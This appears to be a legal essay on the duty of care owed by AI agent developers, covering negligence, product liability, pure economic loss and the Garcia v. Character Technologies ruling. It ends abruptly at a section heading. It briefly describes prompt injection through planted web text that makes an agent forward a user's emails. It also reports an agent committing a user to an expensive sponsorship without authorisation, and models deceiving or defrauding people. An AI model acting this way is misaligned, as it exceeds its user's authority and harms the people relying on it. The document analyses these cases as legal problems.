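# The duty of care that AI agent developers owe to users: protection from manipulation, misuse and harm

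## What does it mean to owe someone a duty of care?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people in particular ways. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, doctors to patients, and manufacturers to the people who use what they make. An AI agent is an AI system that acts toward a goal on a user's behalf, such as by browsing, buying or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Courts and legislatures are now working out what the companies that build and offer these agents owe the people who rely on them. Most of the lawsuits so far are in the United States, where the law on duty of care comes mainly from state court decisions in individual cases and only partly from statutes.

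Suppose a user asks an agent to book three nights in Lisbon in May for less than €150 a night, and gives it access to a credit card and an email account. Three things can go wrong for the user. The company behind the agent may earn commission from certain hotels and may have built the agent to favour them at the user's expense. An outsider may have planted text in a hotel's web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user (engineers call this prompt injection), causing it to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Even if nobody intends harm, the agent may book three non-refundable nights in March by mistake.

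### From chatbot to agent

Researchers define "agent" in different ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set four tests for inclusion instead of adding another definition. A product had to work with little human oversight, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, be able to change things in the world and not merely converse, and cope with vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, the second test required at least three uses of a tool without step-by-step instructions. A tool is any outside software that the model can operate, such as a search engine or a payment form. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) has a similar list but adds persistent memory and the ability to self-correct.

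For liability, the main difference between a chatbot and an agent is who takes the last step. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares two requests. If a user asks a model to draft an email, the user reads the draft and decides whether to send it. If a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, the agent may compare airlines, enter the payment details and complete the purchase with no further input, leaving the user no chance to catch a mistake first.

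Yao also recounts a real case, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him, without his authorisation, to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

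An agent also holds things that a chatbot does not need, such as passwords and card numbers, so an error can immediately cost the user money. Some personal agents keep their memory between sessions and send messages for the user on WhatsApp or Slack, and the information they accumulate about the user would be useful to anyone with something to sell. Finally, an agent reads web pages and emails written by strangers, who can plant instructions in them and have good reason to do so if the agent holds a credit card.

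### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the branch of law that deals with harm done by carelessness, and its modern form goes back to a dispute over a bottle of ginger beer. In August 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue the drink in a café in Paisley, Scotland. She had drunk most of it before anyone could see that the bottle held the remains of a decomposed snail. She said that it made her ill, and she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, but she had no contract with him or anyone else. Under the older cases a manufacturer was generally liable for careless work only to the other party to its contract, unless the article was dangerous in itself or the maker knew of the danger. In *Winterbottom v Wright*, a coachman thrown from a badly maintained mail coach had lost because he had no contract with the defendant. One judge in that case warned that if courts went one step beyond the contract,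 they would have no reason not to go fifty.

Three of the five judges in the House of Lords took that step in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). Lord Atkin reasoned that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts they can foresee would be likely to injure their "neighbour", meaning anyone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind. The other two judges in the majority did not expressly adopt this principle, and lawyers at first read the case as a rule about manufacturers. Lord Atkin's principle only later became the foundation of negligence law across the common law world. The Lords decided that Stevenson owed a duty if Donoghue's story was true, but he then died and the case settled, so no court ever found that there had been a snail.

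In Donoghue v Stevenson, Lord Atkin stressed that the consumer had no chance to inspect the drink. The user of an agent is in much the same position, since nobody can open up a model and check it for defects. But he was discussing injury to a consumer's life or property, and most of what a booking agent can do wrong injures neither.

American law has the same structure. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a plaintiff must ordinarily prove: a duty, a breach of it, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. The causal link has two parts, so the usual count is five elements.

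Duty is the easiest of these to establish when the harm is physical. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it. An agent developer can therefore owe a duty of care to people with whom it has no contract, such as the owner of a computer the agent damages.

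A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of precaution considered reasonable. Taking a risk is not by itself a breach. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not negligent, whereas speeding at night on a winding residential road probably is negligent. Courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. In the Lisbon case, the parties would argue about whether a reasonable developer would have made the agent show the dates and price and wait for the user's approval before paying.

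Even if the developer breached its duty, the plaintiff must still show factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the breach. If the breach was leaving out a confirmation screen, but the user always clicks "confirm" without reading, the screen would not have prevented the harm and the claim fails. Factual cause can also be hard to trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

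Courts use proximate cause to limit liability as a matter of policy. The link between breach and injury must be direct enough, and the injury must typically be of a kind that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Yao argues that language models make this test hard to apply, because a developer cannot predict which error a model will make, and a user cannot predict which route an agent will take. Other scholars reply that courts can look at the class of harm instead of the particular instance. This seems right, since Stevenson did not have to foresee the particular snail in the ginger beer, and a company that sells a booking agent can foresee that some bookings will be wrong. But, as Yao says, foreseeing errors in general does not settle how a court should divide the blame between a developer and a user who gave a vague instruction. California's statute AB 316 does at least bar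 anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously.

The remaining requirement is damage, which includes injury to the body and damage to property. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from either, such as three wasted hotel nights. Ramakrishnan (2026) gives a starker example in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. If a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a consumer, existing negligence doctrine may leave the consumer with no claim against anyone.

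### Product liability and consumer protection

Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability might also apply. It requires the plaintiff to show that a commercial seller sold a product that was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. In principle, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the seller was careless. One reason courts give is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures.

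Liability then depends on what "defective" means. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of state law, sorts defects into three kinds. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law textbook, reprints the definitions.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule in 2007 to Tiburicio Ledesma's claim that the rear axle assembly of his new Ford pickup had come apart and made him crash. A jury had awarded him $215,380, but the court ordered a new trial because the trial court had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and its absence leaves the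 product not reasonably safe. A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe.

Only a manufacturing defect gives rise to truly strict liability, as the law firm Reed Smith (1998) pointed out when the Restatement was new, while claims about design and warnings depend on what was reasonable. The common practice of calling all of this "strict" liability is therefore misleading. When an agent books the wrong month, its copy of the software is usually identical to every other copy, so there is no departure from the design. The plaintiff would probably have to argue that a safer design was feasible, such as one with a spending cap or a pause before payment, or that the provider should have warned about planted instructions. Either argument comes close to proving carelessness.

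American courts have also not settled whether software is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved the question. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot Character.AI as a product and let liability claims go forward. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the ruling a complete game-changer, but it is one trial court's decision on a motion to dismiss, which limits its weight. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does count software and AI as products. It imposes strict liability and presumes a product is defective when a company fails to disclose evidence, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The EU withdrew a companion proposal on AI liability in February 2025, so claims based on fault still depend on general tort rules.

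Unlike negligence and product liability, consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive conduct toward consumers whether or not anyone sues for an injury. Public agencies can enforce it on their own initiative. Plaintiffs may also add consumer protection claims to a product suit (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026).

### Three meanings of one phrase

Politicians and campaigners who say that AI companies should have a "duty of care" can mean any of three things, and they do not always say which.

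A duty of care may mean the duty in negligence law, which judges created, which applies by default, and which an injured person enforces after the harm. It may also mean a duty that a legislature creates. The best-known American example is the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress. Fathom describes its core as a duty on the operators of online platforms to protect minors from harm. A legislature can choose who owes the duty, which harms it covers, and who may enforce it, so a statutory duty can be far narrower than the one in negligence or cover harms that negligence leaves out. When a company violates a statute and causes the harm that the statute exists to prevent, courts will often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

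The phrase may instead mean the care that a fiduciary owes. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must serve the interests of a person who relies on them, and owes that person loyalty as well as care. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) explains that in the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and owes the principal a fiduciary duty of loyalty. The word "agent" causes confusion here because an AI agent is software and cannot owe anyone a duty. Any such duty would have to fall on a company.

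The choice of meaning matters in the Lisbon case. If the agent books a clean, safe hotel within budget, but picks it because the hotel pays the agent's provider a commission, the user has suffered no injury that negligence law would recognise. But a human fiduciary who secretly did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty.

### From the model to the user

So far "the company" has been shorthand for what are often several companies. A model developer trains the underlying model. A provider builds an agent on it and offers the agent to users. A deployer is a business that uses someone else's agent in the service it offers users, as a travel site might. One firm can fill several of these roles, and the names vary. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Nearly all of the 30 agents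 that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude and Gemini families of models, so a few developers supply the models for most of them.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent as a coordinating wrapper that sends a task to an outside language model, receives recommended actions, and activates tools that may belong to still other firms. The wrapper then assesses the result and repeats the process. The paper assigns the wrapper ultimate responsibility for protecting the user from harm because it accepts the recommendations and activates the tools. Yet the paper would also make users responsible for safe use once they agree to the terms, except for serious bugs.

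*Regulating AI Agents* warns that software companies have in some settings pushed risk management onto end-users, which works badly when the people responsible lack practical control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that no single participant has a complete picture either. Users know best what they want the system for, but may not know about limitations that someone earlier in the supply chain has already found.

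A better starting point is to ask who is best able to prevent the harm, the question that Pan, Swaroop and colleagues put first in *Position*, a paper on agents and liability. In the case of the text planted on the hotel's page, the model developer can train the model to resist such instructions. The provider can stop the agent from sending emails without the user's approval, and a travel site that deploys the agent can decide which pages it visits. The user can do very little except withhold the access that makes the agent useful.

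The law can already hold more than one company in the supply chain liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that American product claims can generally be brought against any manufacturer, distributor or seller in the chain of commerce, and that the revised European directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components. Those makers could include the company that trained the model. But it is hard to tell which company was at fault, at least until a lawsuit forces them to hand over documents. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 240 safety-related entries for the 30 agents they studied, and found no public information for 135 of those entries.

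## Which kinds of harm does the duty cover today?

A user who sues the right company may still lose, because negligence law does not cover every kind of harm. In the United States, it covers death, physical injury and property damage from almost any careless act. It covers emotional harm only in a few situations, and purely financial loss mostly when the two sides already have a special relationship. The same faulty agent can therefore leave one user with a strong claim and another with no claim, depending on the kind of harm each suffers.

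### Bodily injury and property damage

If an agent that runs a smart home malfunctions and the house burns down, the owner can rely on the general duty of reasonable care, which covers property damage and bodily harm. Suicide counts as bodily harm, so a family that sues over one, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, does not have to rely on the narrower rules about emotional distress.

Courts can impose a general duty to avoid causing physical harm because physical accidents usually affect few people. Farnsworth (2016) points out in *The Economic Loss Rule* that a slippery pavement or a badly driven car endangers only the people nearby. Money is also a poor substitute for a lost leg, so few people would accept the risk in exchange for a payout.

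The main exception is harm caused by words. Ramakrishnan cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for an encyclopedia with dangerous mistakes about mushrooms, partly out of concern for free speech. A chatbot that calls a poisonous mushroom edible is rather like that encyclopedia. Jane Bambauer's essay *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) discusses the question of duty for chatbots. People who give careless advice seldom owe a duty to those who act on it, so the claim that a chatbot's maker owes more needs justification. This doubt is weaker for agents, because paying a bill or unlocking a door is an action, and a court could treat careless design of that behaviour like any other careless design.

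The duty's coverage of property harm is also limited. Ramakrishnan imagines a malfunctioning agent that keeps entering somebody's online database. It damages nothing, but the owner spends heavily on investigating and guarding against the intrusions. A person who did this might be violating the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, yet tort law gives the owner no remedy.

### Emotional harm

American courts recognise no general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, even when it is severe. Distress that follows from a physical injury is part of the damages for that injury. Without such an injury, the plaintiff must fit an exception. One covers people who see a close relative negligently killed, and another covers people whom the defendant's carelessness put in physical danger. A third covers a few relationships, such as the one between an undertaker and the family of the dead.

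The relationship between a seller and a consumer rarely creates a duty to avoid causing emotional distress. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey court held that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians who suffered distress after eating its meat-filled food. Courts worry that distress is hard to verify and that almost any careless act will upset somebody.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI model that talks to an underage user in a highly sexualised way and leaves the child severely distressed. Under the existing rules, the child has no claim in negligence against a careless developer, because the child was never in physical danger and did not see a relative die.

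### Financial loss

The leading case on loss caused by damage to someone else's property is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged the steamship *Bjornefjord*, and the people who had chartered it lost the use of it for two weeks in August 1917. The dry dock settled with the ship's owners, and the charterers sued for their own loss. They won in both lower courts, but the Supreme Court held that someone who damages property is not liable to a third party merely because that party had a contract with the owner that the wrongdoer didn't know about.

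Losses can spread much further when people rely on a careless statement. *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (Cardozo, 1931) concerned accountants who had certified that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., was worth just over $1 million when it was insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of fictitious sales into the ledger, and there was evidence that the accountants never checked the entry against the invoices. They had supplied 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. Ultramares lent Stern money relying on one copy, lost the money, and won a jury verdict of $187,576.

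New York's highest court held that the accountants owed Ultramares a duty not to commit fraud, but no duty of care. A duty of care would have exposed them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Cardozo distinguished an earlier case in which public weighers had given a buyer of beans a certificate stating the wrong weight. That buyer could recover the overpayment because the purpose of the weighing was to inform the buyer.

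A foreseeability test would not have protected the accountants from liability, since anyone could foresee that lenders would read a balance sheet. Chief Justice Hecht of the Supreme Court of Texas has defended the economic loss rule by arguing that it limits liability more definitely than foreseeability can.

The other main reason for the rule is respect for contracts. Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's Restatement on economic harm, notes that financial losses usually arise from a deal. The parties can consider the risk beforehand and insure against it, investigate it or bargain over it. Under the Restatement, a party to a contract therefore cannot sue in tort for pure economic loss caused by the other party's negligence in negotiating or performing the contract. In Farnsworth's example, anyone injured by an exploding toaster can sue in tort, but the buyer of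 a toaster that won't toast is left with remedies in contract.

Farnsworth rejects the idea that financial harm matters less, citing the victims of Bernard Madoff's fraud. The Restatement requires a specific reason for each duty to avoid causing economic loss, but it does not presume that new kinds of claim must fail, a starting point Farnsworth calls agnosticism. Courts widely recognise two such duties. Clients can sue lawyers, accountants and other professionals for careless work, and people outside any contract can sue a defendant who invited them to rely on careless words or acts, if their reliance was reasonable.

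The Lisbon user whose agent booked the wrong month has almost certainly accepted the provider's terms of service. Contract law then governs the lost money, and the terms may limit what the provider has to pay. This arrangement suits a shipping company with lawyers better than someone who clicked "I agree". Farnsworth defends the exception for professionals partly because clients are in no position to negotiate with them, which is just as true of people who use agents. But he also relies on the fact that professionals need a licence, and developers of AI agents don't.

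European law also restricts claims for pure economic loss. English courts usually ask whether the defendant assumed responsibility toward the claimant before they allow a negligence claim for such loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, does not cover it. The Directive does cover medically recognised psychological harm and the destruction of data that a person does not use professionally, which is more than most American courts would allow.

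### Liberty and reputation

False imprisonment is an intentional tort, and most common law courts do not let people sue over a detention caused by carelessness. Ramakrishnan describes a shop that uses an agent to spot suspected shoplifters and lock the doors to hold them. If the developer never tested the agent properly and it locks in an innocent customer for an hour, that loss of freedom is not an injury that negligence law ordinarily recognises. Some courts have hesitantly considered a duty to take care not to deprive people of their liberty.

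Reputation is better protected, because defamation law does not always require an intent to harm. A private individual can generally win by showing that the publisher of a damaging falsehood was careless about whether it was true. Some courts also allow ordinary negligence claims when careless conduct, rather than a statement, damages a reputation, but they tend to reject negligence claims that are really about defamation.

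### The gap that agents open

These limits matter less when the wrongdoer is human, because the intentional torts protect many of the same interests. For example, someone who lies to get another person's money commits deceit, and someone who torments a child may be liable for intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

An AI agent can do either of these things without any human intending it. In Ramakrishnan's example of a fraudulent sales agent, the developer didn't lie or intend the agent to lie, so it did not commit deceit. The developer was negligent, but the consumer lost only money. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole".

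He illustrates the point with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the market, and a stranger buys shares on its advice and loses money. The trader owes the stranger nothing, even if all this was foreseeable. The standard rules provide no basis for treating a company that carelessly releases a fraudulent agent any differently, though most people would think its position is very different.

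The gap in coverage is somewhat smaller than the examples suggest. A company that releases a model it knows causes children severe distress may be reckless, which is enough for a claim over outrageous conduct. A consumer deceived by a shop's AI agent may also have a contract claim against the shop. Neither claim is available when the developer was merely careless and the victim had no contract with anyone worth suing.

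### A duty not to release agents that commit wrongs

Ramakrishnan rejects the obvious fix, a general duty to take care not to cause distress or financial loss, because it would cover far too much. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users grieved. One wrote that the replacement, GPT-5, was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Under a general duty to avoid severe distress, a company might face a lawsuit every time it retired a model that people had grown fond of.

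He also rejects a narrower duty not to enable fraud. Under that duty, a programmer who teaches a teenager to code could face a trial if the teenager later cheated people online. That might be fair if the programmer had strong and specific reason to expect it, but such suits ought to be rare.

Under his own proposal, developers would owe a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did them. A court would ask whether the agent's behaviour matched a recognised wrong, such as fraud, and then whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent it. The developer would not be liable merely because the agent misbehaved.

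Ramakrishnan offers four grounds for the duty, some stronger than others. The first is that many developers have promised governments, including the US government, to guard against models that behave in these ways. A company should perhaps not be able to make such a promise and then deny the responsibility. Estoppel usually requires the victim to have relied on the promise, and most victims will never have heard of the promise. Ramakrishnan answers that governments sought the promises partly to protect such people, and may have held back from regulating because developers made them. He compares this to the early history of product liability, when judges turned a seller's implied promise of quality into a duty owed to everyone.

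He also points out that courts have created new torts, such as invasion of privacy, when the old ones fell too far behind ordinary ideas of right and wrong. He thinks a large majority of people would agree that developers have a strong moral duty of this kind. This is plausible, but he cites no survey.

Dependence is another reason to cover financial loss, since courts have been more willing to protect against it when one side is vulnerable and relies heavily on the other. A person who reasonably trusts what a fraudulent agent says depends on its developers to have taken care. Ramakrishnan is less sure about protecting victims who were foolish to believe the agent, because that would bring back Cardozo's worry about unlimited liability.

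The last ground is that the developer made the agent, including its tendency to do wrong. Ramakrishnan cites the recent case of Andrew Caspersen, who worked for the investment bank PJT Partners. According to the complaint, he stole an $8.1 million fee that a client owed the bank, and when the back office asked about it, he gave an explanation his colleagues should have seen through. To replace the money, he used his work email and a genuine document from the bank's files to sell a charitable foundation a fake investment for $25 million. The foundation sued the bank for negligent supervision.

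New York's highest court let the claim go ahead in *The Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, Inc* (2023), although the foundation had lost only money and had never been the bank's customer. The dissent invoked *Ultramares* and warned of limitless liability. Cannataro replied for the majority that the claim is limited because the employer must have known, or had reason to know, that this employee was prone to this kind of wrong, and the harm must be connected to the job.

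*Moore* supports Ramakrishnan's argument, but less strongly than he suggests. The court was deciding only whether the complaint stated a valid claim, and it based the duty on the relationship between employer and employee, which a developer does not have with its software. Cannataro also wrote that Caspersen's heavy drinking and obsessive trading did not put the bank on notice of fraud, because they were not acts of dishonesty. Ramakrishnan argues that fraud by AI agents is foreseeable because researchers have seen frontier models deceive people in tests, but a court that followed *Moore* closely might want evidence about the particular model, such as the developer's own test results.

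Even the full duty would leave out much of what can go wrong for an ordinary user. A human assistant who mistakenly booked March instead of May, or whom a stranger tricked into forwarding private emails, would have committed no crime or intentional tort. Ramakrishnan is open to borrowing from other bodies of law. If a small business's customer-service agent malfunctions and makes an offer that a customer accepts and relies on, he sees a plausible case for letting the customer recover from a careless developer. He leaves the details to later work.

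### Proving carelessness from the malfunction itself

Even when the duty covers an injury, the plaintiff still has to prove a breach. Ramakrishnan's other proposal is meant to make that easier. Suppose a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, or agrees with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he then kills her. Under the ordinary rules, the plaintiff must produce evidence that the developer was careless, or the judge can end the case before it reaches a jury. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs in cases this bad would usually find such evidence. But finding it costs money, which lowers what they can get in a settlement and may deter some from suing.

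Independent expert witnesses are particularly hard to find. Many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for the leading developers, and some probably still own shares in them. Independent testing organisations also need the developers' cooperation to access the models.

Under a proposed behavioural malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff would show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, and a jury could infer carelessness from that alone. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a serious legal wrong in a human, or as conduct that defies clear expectations of safety. They could also ask whether the model did something its developer specifically meant it not to do. The plaintiff would also have to prove injury and causation, and the jury could still side with the developer. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had taken reasonable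 care.

The idea has a precedent in *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from a type of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. AI malfunctions may not be of that type. A model used in millions of conversations will probably produce something terrible in a few of them even if its developer took every reasonable precaution. That is a reason to prefer the milder version, which lets the developer explain to the jury what it did without having to prove it wasn't negligent.

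The doctrine would not help the Lisbon user either. Booking the wrong month defies a clear expectation, which would make breach easier to prove, but the developer owed the user no duty.

### The alternatives to negligence

Vicarious liability would fill the gap more directly. An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Several scholars propose making developers or users liable in the same way for the "torts" of their AI systems. The consumer whom the sales agent defrauded could then recover damages without proving that anyone was careless.

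Ramakrishnan objects that this approach makes liability depend on how the model behaved, when it should depend on how the company behaved. Suppose a user says something to one of a company's chatbots that shows she is suicidal. A week later she asks another of the company's chatbots about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second model had no information about her and did nothing unreasonable, so there is no "tort" for which the company could be liable. But the company could have monitored all its models for such signs.

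Carelessness is also hard to define for a model. One suggestion is to compare the model's error rate with that of human professionals. Ramakrishnan objects that if most doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, its error rate will become the professional average, so it can never fall below the standard.

These objections apply mainly to using vicarious liability for a model's carelessness, or as a replacement for negligence. They are much weaker against a rule that makes developers liable for a model's fraud and similar wrongs in addition to their ordinary duty of care. Ramakrishnan accepts that attributing such wrongs to an agent poses little conceptual difficulty. His better argument against this limited version is that it makes only the agent's principal liable. A testing firm that grossly failed to notice that a model tended to defraud people might escape liability, and so might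 an open-source developer whose model runs on someone else's computer.

Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even when they had taken all reasonable care. Gabriel Weil argues for it, together with punitive damages, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The case for it is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so even a careful developer can impose serious risks on others. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. But they are reluctant to extend it to new activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, and typically decline to apply it to a dangerous object that has left its maker's control. Ramakrishnan's main worry is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause while others receive much of the benefit, so developers might withhold capabilities that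 would leave the public better off.

Strict liability may make no difference to a user who has lost only money. The existing doctrine on dangerous activities covers physical harm. It removes the need to prove carelessness, but a defrauded consumer's problem is that the law does not protect against purely financial loss at all.

Product liability has a similar weakness, because the toaster rule applies here too and courts have rarely let consumers recover for distress alone. Catherine Sharkey argues for it in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), drawing on medical device law, where lawsuits work alongside federal regulation. Product liability does suit agents in one respect, because some states test whether a product was as safe as consumers expect, and consumers don't expect a shopping agent to commit fraud.

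Ramakrishnan adds that product liability focuses on commercial sales and consumers' interests, so it can neglect bystanders and may not reach a model that escapes during internal testing. These gaps are important for AI in general but matter less for people who use agents, since they are the consumers product liability was built to protect. In later work with Kenneth Abraham, *Untangling AI Liability*, Sharkey argues that negligence should cover some harms, product or strict liability should cover others, and the rest should carry no liability.

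## What have courts decided in suits brought by users and their families?

Most suits that users and their families have brought against AI companies concern suicide or serious mental illness after long conversations with a chatbot. They have led to one detailed ruling on the law, several settlements and, by early December 2026, no reported verdict. None of the main cases involves an agent that booked or paid for anything, but some of the same companies now build agents, and judges will probably start from these cases when somebody sues over an agent.

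### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The detailed ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The account below is therefore Garcia's, and no court has tested it.

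Character.AI is an app for chatting with invented characters, and it was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. Sewell downloaded it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. The characters imitated nervous stuttering, and an ellipsis appeared beside their names as if they were typing. When users asked, many characters insisted they were real people. Some of Sewell's conversations with the characters were sexual.

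Within a couple of months he was addicted. He quit his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found the phone, exchanged a few messages in which the character asked him to come home to her, and killed himself.

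Character Technologies, the company behind the app, argued that it owed Sewell no duty of care because it had no special relationship with him. In Florida, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide, but a hospital can have one because it has custody of its patients. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had custody of Sewell but argued that the company's control over the app was enough. Judge Conway noted that she cited no legal authority for this.

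The judge found a duty under Florida's ordinary negligence rule. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court had held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others." The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the danger, citing among other things warnings from Google employees that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. The judge concluded that, if these allegations were true, releasing the app to the public created a duty to lessen the risk or take precautions.

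This reasoning does not depend on Sewell's age or on features specific to companion chatbots, so it would also apply to a developer who releases an agent that could foreseeably injure people. But Garcia sued over a death, and the ruling does not extend the duty to financial losses.

Most of Garcia's other claims survived. The defendants objected to her failure-to-warn claim because she had not shown that she usually read warnings. Judge Conway held that it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Garcia also relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. That claim survived largely because neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulation. Judge Conway also allowed a claim over the subscription fees and personal data that the defendants received from Sewell.

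Judge Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wrote that in Florida the conduct must typically involve offensive physical contact, and Sewell's interactions had all taken place through a screen. On that reading, hardly any chatbot user could use this tort to get around the limits on negligence claims for distress, even though it requires only recklessness. She added that the conduct was in any case directed at Sewell, and that his mother was not present.

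### The claim against Google

Garcia also sued Google, which neither made nor distributed the app. The ruling on the claims against Google matters for agents because most of them run on a model that another company trained.

Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and the combination makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders of Character Technologies developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. She said that Google refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the founders left to start their own company. She also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google.

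Judge Conway held that Garcia's allegations were sufficient for the component claim against Google. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing infrastructure without which the app could not have existed. She identified the model's human-like manner as the defect. Conway held that it would not be enough if the founders had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public.

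The allegations were also sufficient for a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Google's internal reports on the dangers of LaMDA could show knowledge. On substantial help, the judge distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In that case the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter responsible for attacks by Islamic State, whose members had used the platform just as everyone else did, whereas Google had fitted its services to one customer's needs.

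A model developer that sells the same access to thousands of agent providers looks more like Twitter on this point. The component rule offers it less protection, because a supplier of a defective part can be liable no matter how many customers buy it.

### How much the ruling settles

A judge who refuses to dismiss a case decides that the law could provide a remedy if the plaintiff proves what she alleges. Judge Conway did not find that Character.AI was defective, that anyone was careless, or that the app caused Sewell's death. She left some points of law open to reconsideration. Other judges do not have to follow her ruling, and Florida's courts can disagree with it because she was a federal judge applying Florida tort law.

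The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* could not automatically appeal, according to the case page of the free-speech organisation FIRE, which also calls the judge's treatment of the First Amendment cursory. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE urged the judge to let an appeals court consider the speech question early, since early decisions about a new technology tend to shape later ones. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope about how their cases will end.

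In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the most influential case so far. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. As in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case ended before anyone had to prove the facts. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

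### Raine and the California cases

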